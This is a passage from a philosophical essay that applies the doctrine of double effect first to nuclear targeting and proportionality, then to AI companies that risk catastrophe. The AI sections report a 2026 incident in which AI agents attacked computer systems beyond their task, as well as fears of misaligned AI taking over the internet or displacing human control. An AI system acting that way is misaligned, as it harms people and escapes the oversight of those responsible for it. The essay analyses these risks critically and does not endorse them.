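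Lawyers had more influence from the 1990s on. In a 1997 exercise, planners at Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, recommended a particular warhead for a limited strike because it would cause less collateral damage. Government lawyers also objected to targeting the enemy's whole industrial base, and insisted that planners read the term "war supporting industry" literally. In 2013 the Obama administration publicly instructed planners to apply distinction and proportionality, to minimise collateral damage and not to target civilians intentionally. General Robert Kehler, who led a review of the targets then, says his planners also looked for conventional weapons that could do the same job.

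The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) is the most recent published guidance. It requires all plans to comply with the law of armed conflict. Planners must keep the ability to attack enemy nuclear forces and may not rely on a countervalue approach, but their first task is still to threaten "what adversaries value most".

The Trump administration is revising this guidance. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, described a review that the government will not publish, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Colby wants to add limited nuclear options. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) quotes his warning that existing strategic options could have consequences "way out of proportion to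 whatever we're fighting about". Although this wording resembles just war theory, Colby was mainly worried that a president would refuse to order such a strike. A just-war theorist would object to the harm to enemy civilians even if the president were willing to order the strike.

Britain and France have made less effort to move their targeting away from cities. Lewis and Sagan observe that both countries, at least until recently, explicitly targeted Soviet and Russian cities as their main deterrent threat. In "Distinction Without a Difference", Steve Fetter and Sébastien Philippe have since described a British shift from targeting the population to targeting the leadership. The shift makes little difference if the leaders are in Moscow, where a strike on them could kill many of the same people.

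### What counts as a military target

Some defenders of counterforce think American plans are plainly lawful. Keith Payne of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, argued this in 2023 with Franklin Miller and two other former officials. According to Dill and Sagan, they hold that the plans comply with the law because the United States has officially given up deliberate attacks on civilian populations. At most, this would show that the plans respect noncombatant immunity, not that they are proportionate, and even whether they respect immunity depends on what counts as a military target.

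Lewis and Sagan think the American armed forces have stretched the term "military objective" much too far. Under a 2013 targeting manual, a civilian airport may be a military objective because the enemy might use it for military purposes later. The manual also covers objects that merely help to sustain a war. An oil terminal could qualify because taxes on its exports pay for the army. By that reasoning, almost any part of an economy could be a target.

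Dill proposes a stricter test, on which an object must contribute to military action in one causal step. An ammunition factory passes, but an exporter whose taxes buy ammunition does not. Walzer similarly distinguishes tank factories from food-processing plants. The American legal scholar Ryan Goodman defends the broader view, which he traces to the Union's attacks on Confederate cotton. The US Navy's legal handbook warns commanders that some allies do not accept that view.

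American planners have also long targeted the enemy's means of political control. Guidance from 1974 called for destroying enough of the leadership and its "control resources" to stop it from governing at home. Miller still thinks that deterrence requires this. He told Dill and Sagan that a dictator must believe that the state he hopes to rule after the war will no longer exist. He also told them that government lawyers had never questioned this approach. A general in the chain of command is a legitimate target, but targeting a party office or police station with no military role is much harder to justify.

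If military targets are defined broadly, the protection of civilians depends mostly on proportionality. When a power station, an airport and a party headquarters are all permissible targets, the people who live around them are safe only if someone decides that their deaths would be excessive relative to the military gain.

### Why proportionality rules out so little

Lewis and Sagan argue that proportionality is a weak check on nuclear planning because the benefits weighed against the harm can be so large. If a strike would limit the nuclear damage to the United States, or preserve it as a functioning society, "almost any degree of collateral damage" could seem acceptable. A planner who expects a strike to save 50 million Americans can in good faith call 10 million foreign deaths proportionate.

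Several former officials told Dill and Sagan that they would judge a nuclear strike mainly by whether it "restored deterrence", which means persuading an enemy who has already used nuclear weapons to stop, rather than by the value of the base or bunker it destroyed. Restoring deterrence is worth far more than any one airfield. But the official commentary on the Geneva Conventions' first Additional Protocol says that military advantage can consist only in gaining ground and in destroying or weakening enemy forces, so sending the enemy a message does not count.

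A philosopher does not have to accept the lawyers' narrow definition. Stopping a nuclear war is surely part of the just cause of defending a country, so on Hurka's account it should count. But this good has little to do with the target. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, describes a secret American war game from 2016 in which Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltics. One group of officials chose to retaliate against Russian forces with conventional weapons. Another preferred to use nuclear weapons on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Destroying those targets would hardly have weakened the forces that fired the missile. Nearly all the expected good would have come from sending a message to Moscow, and a planner who counts that good can make almost any target look valuable enough.

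Ramsey also weighed collateral deaths against world peace, but only when judging threats. The officials do so when judging the strikes themselves. One official told Dill and Sagan that he wanted to destroy the enemy's leadership bunkers, and that he could not think of any amount of harm that the people he knew would consider disproportionate.

In its 1996 advisory opinion for the United Nations General Assembly, which Lewis and Sagan quote, the International Court of Justice held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this was so when a state was defending itself and its "very survival" was in danger. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The court thus left the question open in the kind of case for which Walzer had made his supreme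 emergency exception, and every nuclear state can claim that its weapons are for that case.

### Conventional weapons first

Lewis and Sagan therefore propose a firmer rule, the nuclear necessity principle. The United States would promise not to use a nuclear weapon against any target that it could reliably destroy with a conventional one. They compare proportionality to a law against reckless driving, which leaves a lot to the driver's judgment, and their own rule to a speed limit. Sagan later added that the military should use the smallest possible nuclear weapon against the few targets that are too deep or too well protected for conventional weapons.

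The principle would remove many targets from the plans. Ordinary military factories, for example, are not hardened against bombs, so a planner would have to explain why a nuclear weapon was needed to destroy one. Lewis and Sagan suggest the real reason might be to terrorise civilians. They also think conventional threats are usually more credible, because a president is more likely to carry them out.

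They admit that the rule might be expensive, and that nobody knows how it would affect the risk of escalation. It also depends on an estimate of what conventional weapons can "reliably" do, and a general who prefers nuclear weapons could set the standard for reliability very high. Still, the rule is a clear improvement on proportionality alone, because it protects civilians even when a planner thinks the nation's survival is at stake. If conventional bombs would destroy the target, the importance of destroying it gives no reason to use a nuclear weapon. But the rule does not determine whether a nuclear strike would be proportionate against a target that conventional weapons cannot reliably destroy.

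The size and accuracy of the weapon matter a great deal for those strikes. Sagan compares the Polaris A-1 missile, which American submarines carried in 1960, with the modern American B61-12 bomb. The Polaris had a 600-kiloton warhead, and half of the missiles would have landed more than 5,900 feet from the target. Sagan calls it an indiscriminate weapon. Half of the B61-12 bombs would land within 100 feet of the target, and crews can reduce the bomb's yield to 2 per cent of that of the Hiroshima bomb.

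At its lowest setting, the modern bomb has a yield of about 0.3 kilotons, which is 2 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield of about 15 kilotons and one two-thousandth of the Polaris warhead's. The area that a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so the modern bomb would devastate an area about 160 times smaller than the Polaris warhead would. A strike on a naval headquarters that would once have destroyed the nearest town might now spare most of it.

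These figures best support the view that a nuclear strike could be proportionate, but they describe a single weapon at its lowest yield. The United States also keeps much larger warheads, and destroying a deeply buried bunker may require one. Sagan says that strategists still have to debate whether small, accurate weapons strengthen deterrence, make nuclear war more likely, or do both.

### How many civilians would die

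Dill and Sagan report that estimates of deaths can reach tens of millions even for strikes on narrowly defined military targets. These estimates depend on the choice of targets, assumptions about fallout, and long-range environmental effects. They cite a 2023 study by Philippe and Ivan Stepanov, who modelled the fallout from attacks on China's new missile silo fields.

Fallout helps explain these numbers, even though missile silos are often far from cities. To crush a buried silo, an attacker would probably set off the warhead at or near the ground, where the explosion sucks up soil and scatters it downwind as radioactive dust. A warhead that explodes high in the air produces little local fallout. American guidance from 2019 mentions that planners may choose a higher explosion for this reason, but against a silo this could leave the missile intact.

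An example with invented numbers shows how much casualty estimates depend on assumptions about wind and shelter. Suppose the fallout from an attack on a silo field drifts over 5 million people and gives one in fifty of them a fatal dose, killing 100,000. On another day, the wind carries the same fallout over 50 million people who have little shelter, and one in ten receives a fatal dose, so 5 million die. The attacker fires the same warheads at the same silos in both cases, and he may not know which way the wind will blow on the day he has to fire.

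Official estimates may also leave out many of the deaths. According to a 2018 Strategic Command briefing, planners need to count only "immediate or direct harm" to civilians and may ignore remote harms. The Pentagon defends this in its legal manual, partly on the ground that remote harms are hard to predict. The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees, holding that an attacker must count indirect effects he can foresee. Fallout deaths are hard to classify because some victims would die within weeks and others of cancer many years later.

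The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, warned in 2023 that Strategic Command lacked the information to adequately estimate deaths from fires, damage to modern cities, electromagnetic pulses or changes in the climate. Smoke from burning cities, for example, might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that had no part in the war. The academies published another report on these environmental effects in 2025. One former official told Dill and Sagan that the government had deliberately avoided studying the longer-term consequences of using nuclear weapons.

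If that is true, it is a serious moral failure in itself. A planner who has chosen not to find out how many people his strike would kill has not judged their deaths to be proportionate. Nobody can predict the effects of a nuclear war exactly, so even a careful planner may have to act on a rough guess. Walzer requires soldiers to take care to reduce the harm they foresee, and this requirement would mean very little if they could meet it by choosing not to estimate the harm.

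### One strike, with and without escalation

Suppose an enemy is attacking an allied city with conventional bombs from an airfield in thinly populated country, and keeps its bombers in tunnels that conventional weapons cannot reach. A small nuclear weapon would destroy the bombers and kill 300 civilians in nearby villages. If the bombers keep flying, they will kill 6,000 civilians in the city. The strike would save twenty civilians for every one it killed, and most people who accept double effect would probably call it proportionate.

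Suppose the strike would also raise the chance of a general nuclear war by one percentage point, and that such a war would kill 20 million civilians. The expected deaths from escalation would be 0.01 × 20 million, or 200,000, which would make the strike grossly disproportionate. The expected deaths on each side would be equal if the strike raised the chance of general war by about 0.03 of a percentage point, or 1 in 3,500.

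An official who wanted to restore deterrence would reply that doing nothing is dangerous too, because an enemy who has already used nuclear weapons may use more if he sees no nuclear response. If the strike lowered the chance of general war by one percentage point, perhaps from 5 per cent to 4, it would save an expected 200,000 people in addition to the 6,000 in the city.

| Effect of the strike on the chance of general war | Expected civilians killed | Expected civilians saved |
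|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 6,000 |
| Raises it by one percentage point | 200,300 | 6,000 |
| Lowers it by one percentage point | 300 | 206,000 |

Whether the strike would be proportionate depends almost entirely on a small change in the probability of general war, which nobody knows how to measure. No state has ever answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so there is no record to estimate from, and two sensible advisers could disagree about whether the strike would raise or lower the risk. Kenny's advice to choose the policy with the less terrible worst outcome does not help here, because either choice could end in general war.

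The calculation also counts all civilian deaths equally, whichever country the victims belong to and whoever kills them. Some people think a government may give extra weight to its own citizens' lives, though Dill and Sagan rightly ask how many foreign civilians it may then kill to save a given number of its own. A government might also deny responsibility for people the enemy kills in response, but most people thought the risk of nuclear war would have made it wrong for NATO to defend Czechoslovakia in 1968, even though the Soviet Union would have shared the blame for that war.

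I think the uncertainty counts against the strike. The 300 deaths are nearly certain, while the benefit from restoring deterrence is a guess by people who have a reason to guess high. The government should look much harder for another way to protect the city, such as better air defences or a dangerous ground raid on the airfield. But this is only a presumption. If there were no other way, and the evidence that a strike would calm the crisis were good, I do not think proportionality would forbid it.

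### Whether a nuclear war could stay limited

Walzer argued that even a nuclear war fought under Ramsey's rules would be disproportionate in two ways. Individual strikes would kill too many people for the value of their targets, and the war as a whole would kill too many for its goals, especially since the dead would include many of the people it was supposed to defend. He quoted the French political thinker Raymond Aron, who believed that the costs of a limited nuclear war in Europe would be out of all proportion to anything it could achieve. Walzer also thought that the two sides would almost certainly fail to keep the war limited.

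Aron and Walzer were thinking of Europe during the Cold War, with thousands of weapons and dense populations on both sides. Smaller weapons weaken their point about individual strikes much more than they weaken the worry about escalation. Colby, who wants more limited options, shares that worry. In Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*, he says he fears a surprise attack on the United States less than a local war that spreads. One side might mistake a military move for the start of a total attack and respond on a far greater scale than anyone had expected.

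Colby proposes giving the president credible options between doing nothing and destroying the enemy's society. If a president would otherwise order a massive strike, a small one is obviously better, and an enemy who expects a small response may be less tempted to use nuclear weapons first. But in the 2016 war game, the officials who declined to use nuclear weapons chose a conventional response. A limited nuclear option would make a war more dangerous if it replaced a conventional response, and the Pentagon cannot know in advance whether a frightened president would otherwise choose that or a massive nuclear strike.

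Some American strategists think a country with superior strategic forces can control escalation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), they argue that such a country can use small nuclear weapons without fear, because the enemy would not dare to respond with larger ones. The association calls this approach untested. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (2026), Colby himself warns that an enemy fighting close to home may care more about the outcome than Americans do, and so might be willing to escalate further even with weaker forces.

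Other critics think that the effort to obey the law makes nuclear war more likely. Fetter, Charles Glaser and James Acton argue that ruling out attacks on cities pushes the United States towards threatening the enemy's missiles, which gives the enemy a reason to fire them before they are destroyed. Grisez had similarly suggested that openly aiming at cities might be less bad. Dill and Sagan reply that a country can target military forces without concentrating on nuclear ones, and that American planners have favoured counterforce for many years without causing a nuclear war. The first reply is good, but the second is weaker, because a policy with a 1 per cent annual risk of war would still have a better than even chance of avoiding war for fifty years.

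### What remains of Ramsey's deterrent

Ramsey's claim that a nuclear strike could be just is more plausible now than when he made it. In the early 1960s, submarine-launched missiles often could not hit a naval base without devastating the area around it. A modern bomb could destroy a remote airfield and kill few civilians. Even Lewis and Sagan, who are deeply sceptical of American war plans, allow that a single explosion over a ship at sea or an isolated target in the desert might meet strict standards. They add that such cases are mostly imaginary and have little to do with what planners worry about.

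The same improvements make it harder for Ramsey to explain why his deterrent would work, because he relied on the prospect of collateral deaths and smaller weapons would cause fewer of them. Several of the former officials Dill and Sagan quote also believe that deterrence depends on the prospect of catastrophic harm to civilians. General Kehler feared that strict legal limits might be undesirable for this reason. If these officials are right, strikes limited enough to be proportionate would probably not be frightening enough to deter.

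Sagan thinks they are wrong. He argues that dictators may care little about their people but do care about their armed forces, their hold on power and their own lives, so a state can deter them by threatening only those things. This keeps Ramsey's threat to military forces and adds a threat to leaders, but it doesn't rely on the prospect of collateral deaths, which would make it a much cleaner theory than Ramsey's if it worked.

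There is little evidence that deterrence would work without the threat of catastrophic harm. Dill and Sagan note that in 2010 the United States promised most non-nuclear states that it would not answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, and that no such attack on the country or its allies followed. But nobody has shown that anyone was planning one. Dill and Sagan admit that the effects of deterrence are impossible to predict with confidence, which is as much a problem for officials who insist on threatening catastrophic harm.

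Threatening leaders also brings back the problem of proportionality. Leaders usually live and work in capital cities, and some have deep bunkers that might survive anything but a very large nuclear explosion. Lewis and Sagan suggest attacking weak points such as ventilation shafts instead, which may work in some cases. Where it does not, a state could threaten the leaders' lives only by threatening much of the city above them. Such a strike could satisfy Ramsey's rule against targeting civilians and still be plainly disproportionate.

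The history of American planning supports Tucker's complaint that proportionality gives statesmen hardly any guidance. Ramsey trusted political prudence to rule out strikes that killed too many people, but at least one official who had worked on nuclear policy could not say how many deaths would be too many. The history cannot prove, however, that a just nuclear deterrent is impossible. Officials and planners repeatedly found ways around the limits, as when "urban areas" excluded city centres, but later lawyers and commanders reduced the expected harm, and another government might be stricter.

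## Whether AI developers intend or only foresee the catastrophe they risk

Like nuclear states, several artificial intelligence companies put whole populations at risk for the sake of some good. Their own leaders and staff believe that the systems they are building might kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from people. Most of them plainly hope this will not happen. Double effect may therefore justify their work more easily than it justifies nuclear deterrence, but that depends on what they foresee and what their plans require.

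### What developers say they foresee

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading companies, resigned in protest. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers want), replied that Coxon was correct, so the claim does not rest only on someone who might have exaggerated because he had just resigned in protest. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a system much more intelligent than people. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally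 more concerned.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10 to 25 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) traces this estimate to a 2023 interview, so it may not be Amodei's current view. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. But in September he worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI programs could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

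Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that the worst case was "lights out for all of us". *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying in early September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". It also gives Elon Musk's estimate of around 20 per cent, without a date.

Less prominent employees have made similar admissions. In an online forum discussion, apparently from 2025, someone who works on making Anthropic's models more capable said they did this work because they thought it reduced the overall risk of human extinction. They also saw around a 25 per cent chance that it was "a horrible mistake and immensely harmful for the world", which is an estimate of the chance of great harm, not of extinction specifically.

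Nobody has a reliable way to calculate any of these numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, gave a figure of 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026 and said that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. But double effect depends on what an agent believes, and a developer who sincerely guesses 10 per cent has foreseen a serious risk even if the guess is poor. He has not foreseen the catastrophe itself, since he thinks it will probably not happen.

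None of these people appeals to double effect. Nor does Häggström, who argues that the companies are acting impermissibly because they cannot give meaningful guarantees that their systems will not kill everyone. Some writing on military ethics applies the principle to harm an AI system does in use, such as when a misinformation filter also suppresses true statements. The application to developers below is new. It relies on philosophers who wrote about war and medicine, some of whom might not have accepted it.

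### The act, the end and the means

Double effect requires that the act not be wrong in itself. Training a computer program, testing it and selling access to it seem innocent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon described the same work as "gambling with our lives", which makes it sound wrong. But people also expose one another to some risk of death whenever they drive, and driving is not usually considered wrong in itself.

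Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a one in 10^30 chance of a fatal accident, far less than the risk of crossing a street. Both manoeuvres impose a risk of death, so jumping the bridge is wrong because the risk is far out of proportion to the gain, not because of the kind of act it is.

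Double effect also requires that the harm not be the agent's end. Amodei says he works on AI because it could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Häggström suggests some less noble reasons why companies continue, including commercial incentives, a macho confidence that they can handle the danger, and the belief that somebody else will build the technology anyway. None of these motives includes a wish for catastrophe. Even an executive who cares only about his share price would not aim at extinction, since his company needs customers, though greed may make him careless about the risk.

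Double effect also forbids using the harm as a means to the good. A medicine that an AI system designs would work just as well if the system posed no danger to anyone. In the absence test, one usually imagines the victims gone, but here the potential victims include the customers, so one has to imagine the danger gone instead. The developers pass this test, because a system with the same abilities and no danger would serve them better.

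A critic might raise the closeness problem. Developers deliberately build and sell systems with abilities that could make a catastrophe possible, such as writing software and working for long periods without supervision. Amodei's account of an incident in 2026 suggests an answer. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei thinks that a swarm with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have done catastrophic damage. On this account, a loss of control requires both great ability and bad aims, and developers want only the ability. They are trying to produce one without the other, which is not possible in Foot's cave example, where blowing the fat man to pieces is certain to kill him.

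The Manhattan Project shows the difference between risking a catastrophe and intending one as a means. Häggström recounts that before the first atomic test, in July 1945, some of the physicists wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead, but nobody intended to ignite the atmosphere, since that would have defeated everyone's purpose. Three weeks later the United States dropped a bomb on Hiroshima, where, as Anscombe argued, the deaths were a means of forcing a surrender.

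Like the people who ran the test, AI developers may be reckless, but they do not intend the disaster they risk. Häggström finds the physicists' caution "eerily similar" to a passage in OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, called for further research, and released it.

### How a developer differs from a deterrer

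A nuclear deterrent works by creating danger, while the danger from an AI system is a defect in the product.

| | Nuclear deterrent | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To prevent an attack by making the enemy afraid | To make a useful and profitable system |
| Effect of removing the danger | The enemy has less to fear | The system is easier to use and sell |
| Readiness to kill | Crews train to fire if the order comes | Developers have no plan to kill anyone |
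| How the harm would happen | People carry out the plan | The plan fails, or someone misuses the system |

If a mathematician proved that no AI system could ever escape human control or help anyone build a weapon, developers would be delighted. But a government that learned its missiles could no longer hurt anybody would have to replace them or find another way to deter its enemy. Even Quinlan's deterrent depended on the enemy fearing great damage.

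The natural-law argument against deterrence does not apply to AI developers, because they do not intend to kill the innocent, even conditionally. Kenny tested people by asking whether they would retaliate if deterrence failed, but developers never face a corresponding decision about whether to destroy humanity.

McMahan's argument from risk does not apply directly either. He thought it wrong to risk doing wrong, as a man with a violent temper does when he buys a gun. That man risks committing a deliberate act, but a developer risks an event that he would try to stop. Kenny's claim that killing through reckless disregard for life can be murder is a much stronger objection to developers, because murder of this kind does not require an intention to kill.

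Some critics quoted by VandeHei and Allen say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. If the critics are right, these companies resemble a deterrer in one way, because both benefit from fear. But the companies would only need investors and legislators to believe in the danger. A real catastrophe would not help them, and they would need a real risk only if they could not frighten people without one.

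Anthropic is a more complicated case. Amodei says the company set out to show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that its rivals would compete on safety. That purpose depends on the danger, but a fire brigade's purpose also depends on fires, and firefighters do not intend the fires they put out. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, which also builds the technology that might prove dangerous. Still, Anthropic may add to the danger without intending it.

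### Risk and certainty

The tactical bomber knows that civilians will die, while an AI developer thinks he will probably kill nobody. This difference matters a great deal to proportionality but does not settle what either intends. McMahan's greedy nephew intends his uncle's death by lightning, although the chance of it is one in a million. A pilot may be certain that a caretaker next to the arms factory will die and still not intend that death.

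A better comparison is the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a parent who throws a child out of a burning building to save its life, knowing that the fall may kill it. The bomber's good and bad effects happen together, but the parent's are "incompatible outcomes", because the child cannot both survive the fall and die from it. A harm cannot be the means to a good that it rules out, so if a developer seeks a long and prosperous future for humanity, extinction cannot be the means to it.

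The argument is weaker if the catastrophe comes late. A company might cure several diseases and lose control of its systems two years later. Both effects would then have occurred, but the cures would not have come about through the loss of control.

The encyclopedia doubts that rescuers in such cases merely foresee the risk they impose. It considers a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. He does not intend her death, but the encyclopedia argues that he does intend to impose a risk of death, because he tries to save her by replacing a higher risk with a lower one. It concludes that double effect cannot explain why he may operate.

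Some developers defend themselves much as the surgeon does. Amodei writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The forum commenter thought that working on capabilities at Anthropic made extinction less likely. Both claim to exchange a larger risk for a smaller one. If the encyclopedia is right, they intend to impose the smaller risk.

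This seems too quick. The surgeon needs the operation to be less dangerous than the disease, but he does not need it to be dangerous, and he would prefer a perfectly safe one. The same is true of the developer. Both accept a risk without intending it, whereas a tightrope walker who refuses a net intends one, as does a government that keeps enemy families in danger to frighten their rulers.

The comparison is also less helpful to the developer because a surgeon can find out how many similar patients survived with and without the operation, while nobody has comparable records for superhuman AI. A company that joins a race to make it safer may also speed it up. According to Stanciuc, Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards clearly and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. If every company reasons this way, they may together increase the danger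 while each believes it is reducing it.

Small risks also add up. Häggström points out that anyone who accepts a 2 per cent chance of extinction from one new model would presumably accept it for the next one and for other companies' models. If the chances are independent, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release. Each developer could truthfully say that his latest model would probably do no harm, although the whole series would more likely than not end in extinction. He could hardly claim that he had not foreseen that result, even though he did not intend it.

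A developer who was almost certain of catastrophe would be harder to believe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability at 99.99 per cent. Someone who agreed with him and kept building could not sensibly claim to be working towards a long and healthy future for humanity. He might want money or fame in the meantime, which would be monstrous but would not mean that he intended the deaths. Or he might want the catastrophe. Foreseeing a catastrophe with near certainty is still different from intending it, but it rules out most innocent explanations for continuing to build.

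### Harm done by users and by the system itself

If terrorists used an AI system to design a biological weapon, the developer would have helped cause deaths that other people intended. Altman is willing to accept some harm of this general kind. In an October 2026 interview quoted in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026), he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. He would not give up those benefits to rule out scams and major hacks, because he thinks people will do far more good than bad with the technology.

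When a scammer uses a chatbot, the wrong is his own, and the developer's part in it is close to what Grisez meant by tolerating other people's wrongdoing. Anscombe's servant, who holds the ladder for his criminal master, cannot claim merely to tolerate wrongdoing, because he knowingly helps with a particular crime. A developer who sells to millions of strangers is more like a shop that sells ladders, some of them inevitably to burglars. But a developer who learned that one customer was building a weapon and kept serving that customer would be much more like the servant.

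Altman also said that he would not accept "really catastrophic risk", such as a serious loss of control to AI. This does not obviously fit with his remark about unknown waters, unless he thinks the chance of catastrophe is small enough not to count. He cannot treat a loss of control as he treats scams, because there might be no human wrongdoer to blame. Foot's merchants are a closer comparison, because their own product killed people. Foot counted them as murderers for selling oil they knew was poisonous. A developer has a better defence, because he believes that his product will probably not kill anyone, whereas the merchants knew that theirs would.

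An AI system might also have something like intentions of its own. If it planned to kill everyone, the system would in a sense have intended the catastrophe, but the developer would not have. Nuclear deterrence differs because a government trains its missile crews to be ready to destroy a city, whereas AI developers generally try to train their systems not to kill people. If that training fails, they have mistakenly produced a system that is ready to kill.

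A company that built an automatic weapon to destroy cities, by contrast, would intend their destruction, just as Walzer thought that the designers of an automatic missile system would intend the retaliation. The difference depends on whether the designers wanted the machine to behave harmfully. In the 2026 incident the agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, so OpenAI evidently did not want that behaviour. Amodei thinks that every leading company should now act as if the incident had happened to it. A developer who agrees has been warned about such attacks, though he can still deny that he intends them.

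### People who might welcome replacement

The argument so far has assumed that developers think the catastrophe would be bad. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (September 2026), alleges that many influential people at AI companies hold or lean towards total utilitarianism, a moral theory that could recommend the catastrophe. Under this theory, people should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. If AI systems could feel far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, the theory might favour giving them all the resources, even if humanity died out.

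The commentary offers two main kinds of evidence. The first is an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that another 5 per cent or so accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. The second is an account of personal and professional ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement the commentary describes as close to utilitarianism. The commentary also says that members of the movement lead alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

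This evidence is thin. Critch's figures are one researcher's estimates for a whole profession, and being comfortable with an outcome is different from working to bring it about. Having friends, relatives or former colleagues in a movement does not show that someone accepts the most extreme conclusion critics draw from its ideas. The commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, and claims instead that some utilitarians might accept a *risk* of extinction for an enormous gain in wellbeing. In the terms of double effect, those people would foresee a catastrophe without intending it.

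Häggström's paper, published a year earlier, contains a partial reply. Some philosophers who give great weight to future generations argue that extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent an immense number of future lives. That is a strong reason not to gamble. The commentary's answer is that some of these thinkers count future AI systems among the lives that matter, so a universe full of happy machines might make up for the loss of humanity. But Coxon and Hubinger do not sound as if they would find that consoling. The forum commenter described most employees of AI companies as principled people trying to improve the world or ordinary people with a vague story about doing good.

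Still, a few developers may want AI to replace humanity, and double effect treats them differently. Suppose two engineers write the same code, one to help cure diseases and the other to help machines supplant people. Only the second intends the catastrophe, and an absolutist would condemn what he does however small his contribution. That alone would not mean that his company intends it. Kavka's test for a nation's collective intention, applied to a company, would require it to have plans for the catastrophe and be likely to carry them out.

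A third engineer might bear people no ill will but be prepared to kill them to make room for data centres full of blissful machines. He would pass the absence test, since his data centres would do just as well if humanity had already vanished. But the explorers who dynamite the fat man blocking their way out of the cave would pass it too. Like them, this engineer plans to kill people because they are in his way, so he cannot call their deaths a side effect.

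Well-meaning people might be more likely to seek human disempowerment than human extinction. The commentary cites the utilitarian philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. A developer who agreed might build a system to take over from human governments, believing that this would make everyone better off. If people had not consented to this and could not reverse it, their loss of control would be the kind of catastrophe that other developers only risk. This developer would intend it, because taking control away from people would be his means of improving the world.

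## What double effect would still require of AI developers: proportion, care and consent

Most AI developers do not intend the catastrophe they risk, but under double effect, lack of intent is not enough to justify the risk. The good must also be proportionate to the harm, so it is wrong for a pilot to flatten a village to destroy one truck, even if he does not intend the villagers' deaths. Walzer adds that the agent must try to reduce the harm, even at some sacrifice to himself. Consent is not one of the principle's conditions, since armies do not ask enemy civilians for permission to bomb nearby targets. But AI companies work in peacetime and say that their products will benefit the same people they endanger, so it is fair to ask whether those people have agreed to the risk.

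### How much risk would be proportionate

Suppose a new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Häggström multiplies this by eight billion people and gets an expected 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He stops short of saying the release would be wrong, because decision theorists disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Counting the 10^16 people who might live in the future, an estimate from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the expected loss to ten billion lives. Häggström now considers that argument a detour, because the risk to people already alive is reason enough to worry.

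The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2 per cent, or an expected 160 million deaths, because AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. Häggström does not give his own Faust parameter, but in 2025 he judged that the actual risk was at least 10 per cent and far above what he would accept. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

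Aaronson's reason matters more than his number, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on what would happen otherwise. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company is deciding whether to build a powerful AI system. If all goes well, the technology will save 300 million people from dying early of disease. If it escapes human control, all eight billion people will die. If the company takes part, the total chance of extinction, from its own systems and everyone else's, is 5 per cent. Expected deaths are then 0.05 × 8 billion, or 400 million, and expected lives saved are 0.95 × 300 million, or 285 million.

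| Situation | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by cures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds the system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
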